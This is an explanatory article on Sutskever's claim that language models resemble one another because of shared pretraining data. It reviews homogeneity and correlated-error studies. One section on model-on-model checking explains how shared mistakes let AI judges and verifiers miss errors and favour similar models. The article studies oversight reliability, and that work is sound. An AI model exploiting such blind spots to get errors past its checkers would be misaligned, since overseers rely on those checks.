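# Ilya Sutskever's claim that AI models are alike because they are pretrained on the same data

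## What Sutskever said and how it was received

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies build their models separately, but the models resemble one another. Answering a question from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, the computer scientist Ilya Sutskever said this is because the companies train their models on the same data. The published interview, Patel's *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), is more than an hour and a half long, and less than four minutes of it is about this subject.

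Sutskever co-authored AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that helped start the deep learning boom, and later co-founded OpenAI, where he was chief scientist until 2024. That year he founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI). Nvidia, an investor in SSI, described the company in a press release (2026) as having "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", meaning an AI well beyond human ability that does no harm.

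### The stages of training

Sutskever's explanation depends on the order of the stages in which a company trains a model. Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. The model works through a huge collection of text, mostly from the internet, repeatedly assigning probabilities to what might come next. As it does so, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the word that actually follows slightly more likely. An enormous number of these adjustments produces a base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly. It has not yet been trained to act as an assistant, so it may respond to a question by writing more questions.

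Post-training is all the training after pretraining. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers to instructions. Preference training then makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers that judges prefer. Reinforcement learning (RL) matters most here, and Sutskever describes it in the interview roughly as follows. The model receives a problem and takes perhaps thousands of actions or steps of thought before it produces a solution. A grader scores the solution, and the score becomes a training signal for every step that led there. Companies package such tasks with a way to score attempts, and call these packages RL environments.

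Sutskever sees the main difference between pretraining and RL as how much companies have to choose. When people asked what data to pretrain on, he says, the answer was "everything". In RL, somebody has to decide which skills to train and then build tasks for them. He has heard that every company has teams that create new environments and add them to the training mix, and he suspects they often do so with public tests in mind. He says there are "so many degrees of freedom" in RL, which gives companies more room to make different decisions than they have in pretraining.

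### The exchange on diversity

The subject came up indirectly, when Patel mentioned a popular picture of runaway AI progress in which "a million Ilyas in a server" all do research at once. He asked what copies of Sutskever would add. Sutskever expected diminishing returns. He said that you want people who think differently, and that he was not sure how much value a literal copy of himself would bring.

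Turning to machines, Patel asked why language models from totally different companies are so similar, even though the companies may have used "potentially non-overlapping datasets". Sutskever first questioned the premise, suggesting that the datasets might overlap more than they seem to. Patel wanted to know how to get useful variety from a team of AIs, comparable to the different prejudices and ideas that scientists bring to a problem. The obvious technical method is to raise the temperature, a setting that makes a model pick less probable words more often, but Patel thought that this just produces gibberish.

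Sutskever replied that he believes there has been no diversity among AI models because companies pretrain them on the same data, which makes the pretrained models "pretty much the same". He sees "some differentiation" beginning only in RL and the rest of post-training, because each company's researchers devise their own RL tasks.

Patel then asked about self-play, in which versions of a model compete with one another and learn from the results. Sutskever thought the older forms were too narrow but saw a use for competition more generally. An agent that sees others taking one approach has a reason to take another, which he said "could also create an incentive for a diversity of approaches".

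He cites no study and gives no figure for how much any two companies' datasets overlap, though as a former chief scientist of OpenAI he had presumably seen at least one such dataset. His wording is also inconsistent. "No diversity" is absolute, while "pretty much the same" is looser and describes models fresh from pretraining, which the public seldom uses. Patel had asked about released models, which have already gone through post-training, the stage at which Sutskever says the differences begin. He probably means that base models are nearly interchangeable and that finished models have begun to differ, by an amount he does not specify.

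Neither Sutskever nor Patel says what kind of similarity he means. Two models could make the same mistake in a physics problem and still write very different poems. Patel was worried about research ideas, which are harder to compare than physics mistakes or poems.

Sutskever also never discusses whether one company's model can check another's. He mentions debate between models, and setups in which one language model earns a reward for finding mistakes in another's work, but only as relatives of self-play. He does not address whether a judge trained on the same text as the model it checks might share its blind spots, so anyone who draws that conclusion is going beyond the interview.

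Put in order, the argument has four steps:

1. Companies pretrain their models on largely the same data.
2. This makes their models alike.
3. Later training sets them apart.
4. Competition between agents could create more diversity.

The first step could be true and the second false, because models might be alike for some other reason, such as similar network designs or training on text that earlier models wrote. If the third step is right, finished models should differ from one another more than their base models do, which researchers can check. If every company rewards the same sort of tidy, agreeable answer, post-training would be making models more alike, the opposite of what Sutskever claims. He offers the fourth step only as a possibility.

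### The "age of research"

The remark about pretraining fits into a history of AI that Sutskever gives earlier in the interview. He says AI was in an age of research from about 2012 to 2020, when people tinkered to see whether anything interesting happened. GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, and the scaling laws then gave the field a recipe for improving models. The scaling laws describe how a model's prediction error falls as its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it grow. Companies loved the recipe because a bigger pretraining run was sure to bring some improvement, while money spent on research might produce nothing.

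Sutskever dates this age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, give or take a few years. He thinks it is ending because the supply of text is finite and the scale is already so large. In his view, another hundredfold increase would make a difference but would not transform everything, so "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers".

The similarity between models fits this story. Sutskever says scaling "sucked out all the air in the room", and everyone started to do the same thing, until there were "more companies than ideas by quite a bit". He later uses the shortage of ideas to explain why the whole industry has fixed on self-improving AI as its goal. When Patel asks what it would look like if the current approach stalled, Sutskever answers that it will "all look very similar among all the different companies". He thinks their revenue might still be stupendous, but profits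 would be harder to make because each company would have to work to set itself apart. He adds that he is not sure.

AI models are alike because they share both training data and a training method. A company that gathered entirely new text but trained on it in the standard way would remove only the first cause. In the diversity exchange, Sutskever blames only the data.

Another of his remarks suggests that the likeness may not last. Citing what people say on Twitter, he reports that companies now use more computing power for RL than for pretraining. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, a post on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, fairly calls this a "vague, sketchy source". But if the report is right, and if RL is what makes models differ, they should already be becoming less alike. In the longer run, he expects companies to converge on how to make AI safe, and probably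 on the technical approach too, while their products specialise. One company's AI might excel at litigation, for example, and another's at some other complicated line of work.

Sutskever said the present approach lacks generalization, the ability to apply what one has learned to new situations. Models "generalize dramatically worse than people", he said. He has ideas about the cause but declined to share them. Asked when a system might learn as well as a human and then become superhuman, he said 5 to 20 years.

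Within days he added a clarification on X. According to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025), he wrote that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements and that progress would not stall, but that "something important" would still be missing. The Decoder described him as walking back his comments, which is partly fair. In the interview he had said that current work would "go some distance and then peter out", and in the next sentence that it would continue to improve. He repeated only the second remark in the post. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) says the point about something missing was already clear from the interview.

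### The reception

Commentators wrote mostly about scaling, and the diversity passage got little attention. Neither The Decoder's long summary nor the *Highlights* post mentions it. The *Highlights* post focuses more on Sutskever's doubts, which it argues undermine the case that bigger language models will soon amount to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with the full range of human abilities. A second EA Forum post, *Sutskever refuses to answer the Q*, complains that he treats the arrival of AGI as settled without explaining how anyone will build it.

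The exception is the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who went through the interview point by point in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Second Interview With Ilya Sutskever* (December 2025). On the data, he sides with Sutskever against Patel's premise. He had always assumed that the companies start from mostly the same baseline, filter it differently and feed it to their models in a different order. He assumed that each may hold some data of its own, but that most of them have "most of the data". This is also an outsider's assumption, so it adds a second opinion to step 1 but no evidence.

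Mowshowitz is more skeptical that the similarity matters. He writes that diversity among AIs, to the extent it is useful, "seems easy to get with effort", and he suspects that talk of it is mostly "human copium", slang for a comforting story people tell themselves about a loss. Here the story would be that human teams keep an advantage because people differ from one another and AIs do not. He does not say how to get the diversity, and he calls competition between agents promising and unexplored but declines to say more. Still, the objection is a good one. If he is right, models are alike only because no company has yet had much reason to make them different, and Sutskever has described an industry practice that could change in a year.

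Mowshowitz also doubts the idea of an "age of research" because he does not think research ever stopped in the background while the companies scaled. He finds it weird that people who say AI needs another new idea so often imply that nobody will have one.

Some critics said that Sutskever's views were convenient for SSI, which had raised $3 billion by the time of the interview and had nothing on sale. A reader who commented on Mowshowitz's post observed that an investor in SSI would need to hear a forecast of 5 to 20 years. If the breakthrough were any closer, the start-up would have no time to catch the established companies, and if it were much further off, the start-up would run out of money first. Mowshowitz joked that at some point the strategy of being AI researchers who ask for money "starts to look a little suspicious". *Highlights* guessed that SSI has no fantastic ideas that its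 rivals lack, and that secrecy conveniently hides this. Trencseni (2025), in *What Ilya Sutskever, Satya Nadella, and Sam Altman think about AI progress*, said more gently that Sutskever and the heads of Microsoft and OpenAI are all "shaped by the positions they occupy".

Sutskever's claim that models are alike is convenient for him in the same way, although these critics do not say so. He told Patel that what distinguishes SSI is its "different technical approach", and a different approach is more valuable if everyone else's models are near-copies of one another. This is a reason to want evidence before believing him, but a weak reason to disbelieve him, because outsiders can test the claim without his help. Anyone can put the same question to several companies' models and compare the answers, whereas outsiders cannot check SSI's unpublished research.

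### The framing a year later

AI progressed quickly in 2026, and much of the progress came from the companies that Sutskever had expected to run into limits. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, its president, Greg Brockman, called it a "generational leap", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). A company's praise for its own product is weaker evidence than Patel's change of mind, since Patel had been among the doubters. In late 2025, in remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, Patel said "actual AGI", by which he meant billions of human-like intelligences that can pool what they learn, was a decade or two away. By November 2026, in "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development", he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was how quickly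 AI had advanced in mathematics.

Sutskever's range of 5 to 20 years, counted from the interview, runs from 2030 to 2045, so Patel's new date falls at the early end. The two forecasts differ slightly, because Sutskever was talking about a machine that learns the way a person does, and an AI could conceivably outdo every expert without learning that way. In his clarification on X, he also allowed for continued improvement, so a year of rapid progress does not refute him. The suggestion that current methods would gradually stop producing gains does look weaker than it did. It is hard to say more, because he never named the missing ingredient and outsiders cannot tell how much of the progress came from scale and how much from new ideas.

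The four steps do not depend on any of this. Models can improve very quickly and stay alike while they do it.

SSI has started to scale. On July 27, 2026, it announced a partnership with the chipmaker Nvidia, which invested in the company and gave it access to enough new hardware to increase its computing power about tenfold. "We have research that is worthy of scaling up," Sutskever said. Nvidia did not disclose the sum, but Verdict notes that Bloomberg put it at $5 billion. The research remains secret apart from hints, such as Sutskever's remark in The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab* that it concerns "overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions". The deal is largely consistent with what he had told Patel, that testing a new idea does not require the largest computers but that they do help a company build the best system. SSI was valued at $32 billion at the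 time of the deal and had released no notable model or paper, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026).

A month later, on August 26, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides had invested in SSI, expected the company to release its first language model by early the following week. The article speculated about a model that updates itself as it reads, whereas existing models stop learning once their training ends. But FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026) reported that SSI had released no model, product, paper or public demonstration as of November 14, 2026, and gave a 5% chance of any such release before the end of the year. FutureSearch's longer-range forecast, *When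 Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026), gave a 42% chance that SSI would show the public nothing through 2028.

A model from a company that says it works differently from everyone else would be a good test of whether a different approach produces a different kind of model. No such model is available to test yet, which limits the argument about likeness a little.

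## How alike models from different labs are

Two models can be alike in at least three ways. They can respond similarly to requests that have no right answer, such as writing a slogan. They can make the same mistakes on questions that have a right answer. They can also behave alike when doing tasks, for example by refusing the same requests or taking the same shortcuts. This behavior depends heavily on what a company does after pretraining, so it matters more for the third step of Sutskever's argument. Similar answers and shared mistakes are a better test of the second step, that models are alike.

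### Similar answers to open questions

The best-known evidence comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests that people had typed into a chatbot, and each model answered each request 50 times. To compare the answers, they turned each one into an embedding, a long list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then measured the cosine similarity between embeddings, which treats two lists as arrows and depends on the angle between them. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated.

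Among the 25 models that the paper covers in detail, the average similarity for each pair of models ranged from 71% to 82%. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 81%, and both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of phone cases. The paper describes 1,250 answers to a request for a metaphor about time as falling into two groups, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

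The paper compared these percentages with the scores of answers to unrelated requests, which were only 10% to 20%. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that almost any two answers to the same request would score higher than that, because they share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary even when their ideas differ. So they took the original answers of 43 models and looked at pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The typical pair scored 0.70 to 0.72. Depending on how they sorted answers into ideas, 20% to 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8, the level that the original paper had treated as a sign of convergence. The bottom of the range for different models, 0.71, is therefore about what two answers with different ideas score.

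Some of the effect remains. Jiang and colleagues found that 61% of pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8 for similarity, two to three times the rate for pairs expressing different ideas. But both answers in each pair came from the same model, so the 61% is better evidence that models repeat themselves than that they agree with one another.

The original study also has no human baseline. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so they might well have picked that metaphor too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to test this with a small pilot on three prompts, but they suspected that AI had written most of the "human" submissions and did not use them.

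The critics' most persuasive result for likeness doesn't rely on embeddings. They collected 750 time metaphors from 15 newer models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and had another model label what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, and in 90.2% of the older answers from the 43 models. Weaving appeared in only 13.6% of the newer answers and 3.3% of the older ones, so the two-group description was wrong, but both sets were still concentrated on one image. Time is a favourable case for likeness, though, because it was among the least varied of the twelve topics the critics tried.

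### The one-word census

One-word answers are easier to compare because exact matches can be counted without using embeddings to measure similarity. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) did this with 105 models from more than twenty labs, giving each model 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only.", eight times each. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to releases from autumn 2026.

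"Oak" made up 95% of the trees, "hammer" 95% of the tools and "carrot" 92% of the vegetables. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the total. When asked to pick any word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. Models that avoided the most common answer mostly agreed on the second choice. For example, 91% of the condiments other than ketchup were mustard. Answers varied much more in some categories, such as virtues, where the most common answer, honesty, was only 23% of the total.

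Answers from the 87 models from the major labs were slightly more concentrated than those from the whole field, so small or obscure models do not explain the pattern. The frequency of words in ordinary text does not explain it either. If models had picked among the same answers in proportion to how common each word is, the top answer would have averaged 12% of the total, but it averaged 63%.

Parikh also gives each model a score for how unusual its answers are, called surprisal. It is the negative base-2 logarithm of an answer's share among all the other models' answers, which is less forbidding than it sounds. Suppose half of the other models' cheeses are cheddar and an eighth are gouda. Cheddar then scores 1 bit, because 1/2 is one halving, and gouda scores 3 bits, because 1/8 is three halvings. A model that said cheddar four times and gouda four times would average 2 bits. Each extra bit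 means that an answer is half as likely to come from the rest of the field. (The real formula adds one to every count, so that an answer nobody else gave gets a high score and not an infinite one.)

Scores ran from 1.00 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Microsoft's small model Phi-4. American frontier models averaged 1.54 and models from Chinese labs 1.59, so by this measure the two groups are about equally conventional.

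The census, unlike the Hivemind study, compares models with people. Psychologists have long asked people to list members of categories, and records of people's first answers exist for 20 of the census's categories. On average, the most common answer in a category made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's first answers. Only 31% of people named oak first when listing trees. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories. The clearest exception was countries, where 66% of the people named their own, the United States, while the models named it in 2 of 820 answers.

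Parikh acknowledges that this was not a matched experiment. The people were American undergraduates around 2004 who listed as many examples as they could, whereas each model was asked eight times for a single word. A model that answered "oak" eight times was counted eight times, so repetition by one model could look like agreement between models. Parikh therefore reran the comparison with one vote per model, on the 14 categories with complete human data. The top answer took 75% of the models' votes and 34% of the people's, so different models do largely agree. The 20 categories lean towards ones with an obvious favourite, which probably widens the gap between models and people.

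A question about trees also doesn't test whether models are alike in tone, style or argument. The one-word rule changes some answers. When asked for a painter, models limited to one word name Picasso, but without the limit they name Vincent van Gogh first. The rule made no difference for trees.

Models also differ from one another less than people do on at least one kind of judgement. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, surveyed 500 people and 26 models about 25 quantities that the law leaves to common sense, such as how many minutes a traffic stop should take. The models' answers mostly fell within the human range but varied less, and sometimes a model treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule. The researchers had removed extreme human answers, which should have made the people look more alike.

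Mowshowitz suspected that varied answers would be easy to get with effort, but the evidence is mixed. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the labelling model could classify, but the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise. When Parikh asked an earlier panel of 44 models for an unusual fruit, they moved away from apple, but 44% of the answers were durian, another obvious choice.

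### The same mistakes

None of this proves that models share mistakes. An oak is a tree, so every model that said "oak" was right. Two models could give identical answers to all 96 prompts and still fail on different physics problems.

Good models agree most of the time because they are both right. To measure shared mistakes, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair had missed, and checked whether they had chosen the same wrong option. They used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice results. On Helm, which had 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed among the wrong options. On HuggingFace's leaderboard, which had 349 models and 12,032 questions, mostly with ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared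 with 13% from guessing.

Random guessing is also a weak baseline here. Exam writers deliberately include tempting wrong answers, and students who get a question wrong tend to choose the same one. Without human answers to the same questions, it is hard to tell how much of the 60% is due to similarity between the models and how much is due to the questions.

Pairs of models shared more wrong answers when they came from the same company, but also when the models were more accurate, even if their makers and designs differed. Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, though the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

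Goel, Strüber and colleagues reached the same conclusion about accuracy with a different measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right on 81% of questions by chance. The measure subtracts this chance agreement from the observed agreement, then divides the result by the largest value it could have. If the two models agreed on 90% of questions, the score would be roughly (90 − 81) / (100 − 81), or 0.47. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 means complete agreement. The full version also accounts for each model's confidence and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

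The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models of similar ability from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend. However, all 130 models were on a public leaderboard by early 2025, and the tests were multiple choice.

Newer models show much the same thing. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 free-response mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%. Correlations between pairs of models predicted that all would fail on only about 2%, so failures are more concentrated on particular problems than pairwise comparisons suggest. Seventeen is a small number, though, and some of those problems may have a faulty answer key, which would make every model look wrong.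 In a smaller pool of 15 models, errors were only slightly less correlated between models from different companies (0.46) than between models from the same company (0.53).

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together. For human forecasters, the correlation is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. The exact gap is uncertain because the human range comes from earlier research on other questions, and surprising events raise the correlation by making every forecaster wrong in the same direction. But the questions would have to be very unusual to account for the whole gap.

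### What shared mistakes mean for checking

Companies increasingly have one model check another's work because people cannot read it all. Whether this works depends on how often both models get the same things wrong.

Suppose two models each get 10% of questions wrong, and the second checks the first by answering the same questions. If their errors are independent, both fail on 10% of 10%, or 1%, of the questions. But if the second model fails on 60% of the questions the first gets wrong, both fail on 6%, even though each model is as accurate as before.

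| Out of 1,000 questions | Independent errors | Partly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| First model wrong | 100 | 100 |
| Both models wrong | 10 | 60 |
| First wrong, checker right | 90 | 40 |
| First right, checker wrong | 90 | 40 |

With partly shared errors, the checker can miss six times as many mistakes. It still has the right answer to 40 of the 100 questions that the first model missed, so it can catch those mistakes. The problem is also a little smaller than the table suggests, because two models can both be wrong and still disagree. If they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, as pairs did on Helm, only 36 of the 60 shared failures would look like agreement.

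The invented 60% is realistic. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses in 400 cases that had a trusted answer. The three judges were right 92% of the time on average. When one was wrong, another was wrong too in 64% of cases, 7.7 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. Because there were only two responses to choose from, judges who were wrong on the same case had picked the same response.

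The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.56. By a standard formula, three judges with that correlation provide as much information as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4, independent judges. A majority vote of all three was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than one judge. On 300 cases about safety, the majority was right 68% of the time, slightly less than the average judge at 71%.

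Some of the correlation between models arises because the same cases are hard for all of them. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how hard each case was for frontier models, the average correlation among the six frontier judges they tested fell from about 0.47 to 0.28. They warn that systematic errors in the trusted answers could distort the estimate. Such errors matter more for judges that are right 92% of the time, because a wrong trusted answer makes several good judges look mistaken together.

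A model that grades other models can also favour those that share its mistakes. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. A large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). Kim and colleagues found a similar bias when they used one model's answers to grade another's. Models less accurate than the judge got inflated scores, because the judge counted a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake.

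One remedy is to have a different model check the answers. On medical questions about images, *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that all six checkers were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than wrong answers from other models. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems and measured how much more accurate a model's answers were after keeping only those the checker accepted. If a model is right 60% of the time, for example, and 75% of its accepted answers are right, the gain is 15 points. Gains were largest when the checker came from another family of models and smallest when a model checked itself. They were also smaller when the checker's solutions were more like those of the model it was checking.

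Using a checker from a different company doesn't guarantee that it will make different mistakes, though. Among the frontier judges that Hossain and colleagues tested, errors were about as correlated between companies (0.42) as among three of Google's Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between the errors of frontier models and those of small open-weight models was much lower, at 0.07. Adding five of these weaker judges to six frontier ones doubled the amount of independent information and raised the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. But weaker judges also make more mistakes, which limits their usefulness, and GPT, Claude and Grok on their own had reached 93.3%.

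The kind of task may matter as much as the choice of checker. Lu and colleagues found that checking helped most with mathematics and logic puzzles. A model can quickly verify a completed sudoku that it could not have solved, so it can catch errors it would have made itself. Checking a recalled fact, however, requires the same knowledge as recalling it. If two companies' models had learned the same falsehood from the same web page, neither would be likely to correct the other. Shared errors of this kind would fit Sutskever's explanation, but Hossain and colleagues say that their experiment does not identify why frontier models fail together.

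## Whether pretraining or later training makes models alike

Shared answers and mistakes fit Sutskever's explanation, but they also fit several others. His argument depends on whether companies pretrain on the same data, whether models are already alike when pretraining ends, and whether post-training then makes them differ.

### How much of the data is shared

The biggest source of training data that companies share is Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of the public web. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), it holds over 300 billion web pages and is a foundation for most language models. Those pages probably contain more than 100 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that models read. The archive leaves out pages that require a login, including much of social media.

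*What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2025) lists the data sources that developers reported in the papers published with their models. OpenAI, Meta, Google and Microsoft all used parts of Common Crawl for versions of GPT, Llama, PaLM and Phi. OpenAI, Meta and Google also used Wikipedia and collections of books.

AI companies mostly stopped disclosing their training data in 2023. OpenAI named its sources for GPT-3 but gave none for GPT-4. Meta listed the datasets it used for the first Llama but described Llama 2's only as "a new mix of publicly available online data". Vu and colleagues suspect that copyright lawsuits made companies more secretive. They also found that developers tend to reuse old data and add to it, so the overlap has probably continued. But Meta says it also trained Llama 4 on licensed data and data from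 its own products, which rivals may not have. Outsiders can't tell how much of their current training data competitors have in common.

Two companies can also use the same archive without using the same pages. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* puts typical training sets at 200 billion to 20 trillion tokens. If two companies each drew 20 trillion tokens at random from an archive of 100 trillion, they would share about a fifth of their text. But companies filter out spam and keep what they consider good writing, so they probably share more than that.

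Two huge samples of the web would contain different sentences about oak trees but much the same mixture of facts, opinions and clichés. A model might therefore learn nearly the same things from either sample, even if the two had hardly any documents in common, so Patel and Sutskever could both be right.

### What base models already have in common

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tried to find when in training answers become alike. They used OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, two families of open models whose developers publish a copy of the model after each stage of post-training. Each copy answered each of the 100 open-ended requests from the Artificial Hivemind study 50 times.

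For most requests, a model's 50 answers already had an average cosine similarity above 0.7 after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Preference training and RL raised this only a little. This is weak evidence for Sutskever's claim, because Schaeffer and colleagues found that two answers with different ideas typically score about 0.7 anyway. The experiment also compared each model only with itself, so it is better evidence of when a model starts to repeat itself than of when different models start to agree.

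In a more informative experiment, Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 ordinary examples and 30 metaphors. The metaphors taught the model to write sentences of the form "X is a Y", but avoided the five topics the researchers planned to test: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. The model still favoured one image for each topic except hope. None of those images appeared in the added metaphors, so the preferences probably came from pretraining.

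The researchers then added a single example for each topic. When the example used the image that the model already produced most often, that image rose to between 48% and 92% of the answers, depending on the topic. When it used the sixth most common image, that image reached only 1% to 12%. One example was not enough for implausible images. After one that compared time to a sandwich, the model's most common image for time was still a river. The model began using the sandwich only after five to seven copies of the example.

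Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can amplify a preference but can't introduce one. Their result with repeated examples suggests that this is too strong. Just seven examples in roughly a thousand were enough to teach the model a comparison it would not otherwise have made. Companies fine-tune on far larger datasets, where the amount needed might be different.

Finally, the researchers tested base models directly. When they gave Llama the start of a plain sentence about time, it completed the sentence with images as varied as a rubber band and a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front, as a chatbot might, 87% of the completions used a river. The table shows each base model's most common image with this assistant-style opening.

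| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | OLMo 3 7B (Ai2) | Qwen3 8B (Alibaba) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% |

All three models used "shadow" for doubt and "bridge" for language, and their images for hope were similar. They differed on nostalgia, and Llama differed from the other two on time. That is a lot of agreement for models from three developers, but "pretty much the same" overstates it. The most common answers also changed easily, shifting towards mist, seeds and fog when the prompt included sample metaphors about nature. A base model seems to have several stock images for each topic, and the prompt or later training helps determine which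 one it uses.

Parikh also used the one-word census to measure how alike models were at different stages of training. The scores below are in bits, and a lower score means a model's answers are closer to those of the other models.

| Stage | OLMo 3.1 32B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.88 | 5.82 | 8.69 |
| After SFT | 2.44 | 3.74 | 5.62 |
| After preference training | 2.18 | 3.36 | 5.75 |
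| After RL | 2.15 | 3.26 | 5.92 |

SFT produced by far the largest change in all three, so most of the likeness seems to come from post-training, contrary to Sutskever's claim. But some of the change is just the model learning to reply, since base models often don't answer questions at all.

To get round this, Parikh looked at the probabilities that each base model gave to the most popular answers in a category, usually about six of them. The base models ranked the most common answer first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. For the largest OLMo model, the figure was 68% both before and after SFT, but the most common answer's share of the probability rose from 44% to 58%. So pretraining had already produced most of the ranking, and SFT made the model give the popular answer more often.

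"Serendipity", the models' most common answer when asked to pick any word, is an exception. The largest OLMo base model never gave it in 199 answers. After SFT it was the most common answer, at 14%, although the word appears in only 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples. Preference training then reduced its share to 7%, and RL reduced it to 2%. So at least one answer that models share can first appear after pretraining.

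### Whether shared data are the cause

These experiments support the view that much of the likeness comes from pretraining, but they don't show that shared data cause it. Neither Parikh nor Fortier and colleagues changed the pretraining data. Companies also pretrain with similar network designs and the same objective, predicting the next token, and either could contribute to the likeness.

The census counts against the simplest version of the data explanation, that models give whichever word they have read most often. The models' most common answer was also the one used most often in ordinary text in only 14 of 96 categories. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but it was only 4 of the 828 vegetables the models named. The data could still explain the similarity, because how often people write "carrot" may matter less than how often they use it as an example of a vegetable, which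 Parikh didn't count.

In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models on datasets that ranged from completely separate to identical. They then compared the models' representations, the lists of numbers that a model computes from an input. With few exceptions, more overlap in the data produced more similar representations, both in image models and in language models trained on Shakespeare or short stories. This is the most direct support for the claim that shared data makes models similar. But the models were tiny, both models in a pair had the same design, and models with similar representations don't necessarily produce the same metaphor.

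The same researchers also tested a rival explanation, the "Platonic representation hypothesis", which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that capable models converge because they are learning the structure of the same world. Part of the argument is that the more tasks a model has to do, the fewer ways there are to do them all well. If the hypothesis is right, a company could switch to completely different data and still end up with a similar model.

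Li and colleagues trained two models on identical images of coloured shapes and digits but varied what each had to identify. The models' representations were less alike when one learned shapes and the other learned digits than when both learned shape, digit and colour. Sharing tasks can therefore make models more alike even when the data stay the same. This gives some support to the idea that language models are alike partly because they all learn to predict the next token.

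Both explanations leave much of the similarity unexplained. The structure of the world might lead every model to the same physics, but it doesn't make oak the right answer to "name a tree", and it doesn't easily explain shared mistakes. The pretraining objective rewards a model for matching the variety in what people write. If 31% of people name oak first, a perfect predictor of their answers would say "oak" about 31% of the time. Models say it 95% of the time, so something else must narrow their answers, and the results by stage suggest that it is SFT.

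Models may also be alike because they train on text that other models generated. Vu and colleagues cite an estimate that AI generated up to 40% of the content on popular sites like Quora, and new models train on text from the web. To study the possible effect, they fine-tuned three copies of a small language model, each on its own set of science or mathematics questions. Over 15 rounds, the copies also trained on text that all three had generated. Their performance became much the same, partly because each copy got better at the others' subjects. Copies trained without the shared text stayed worse at those subjects.

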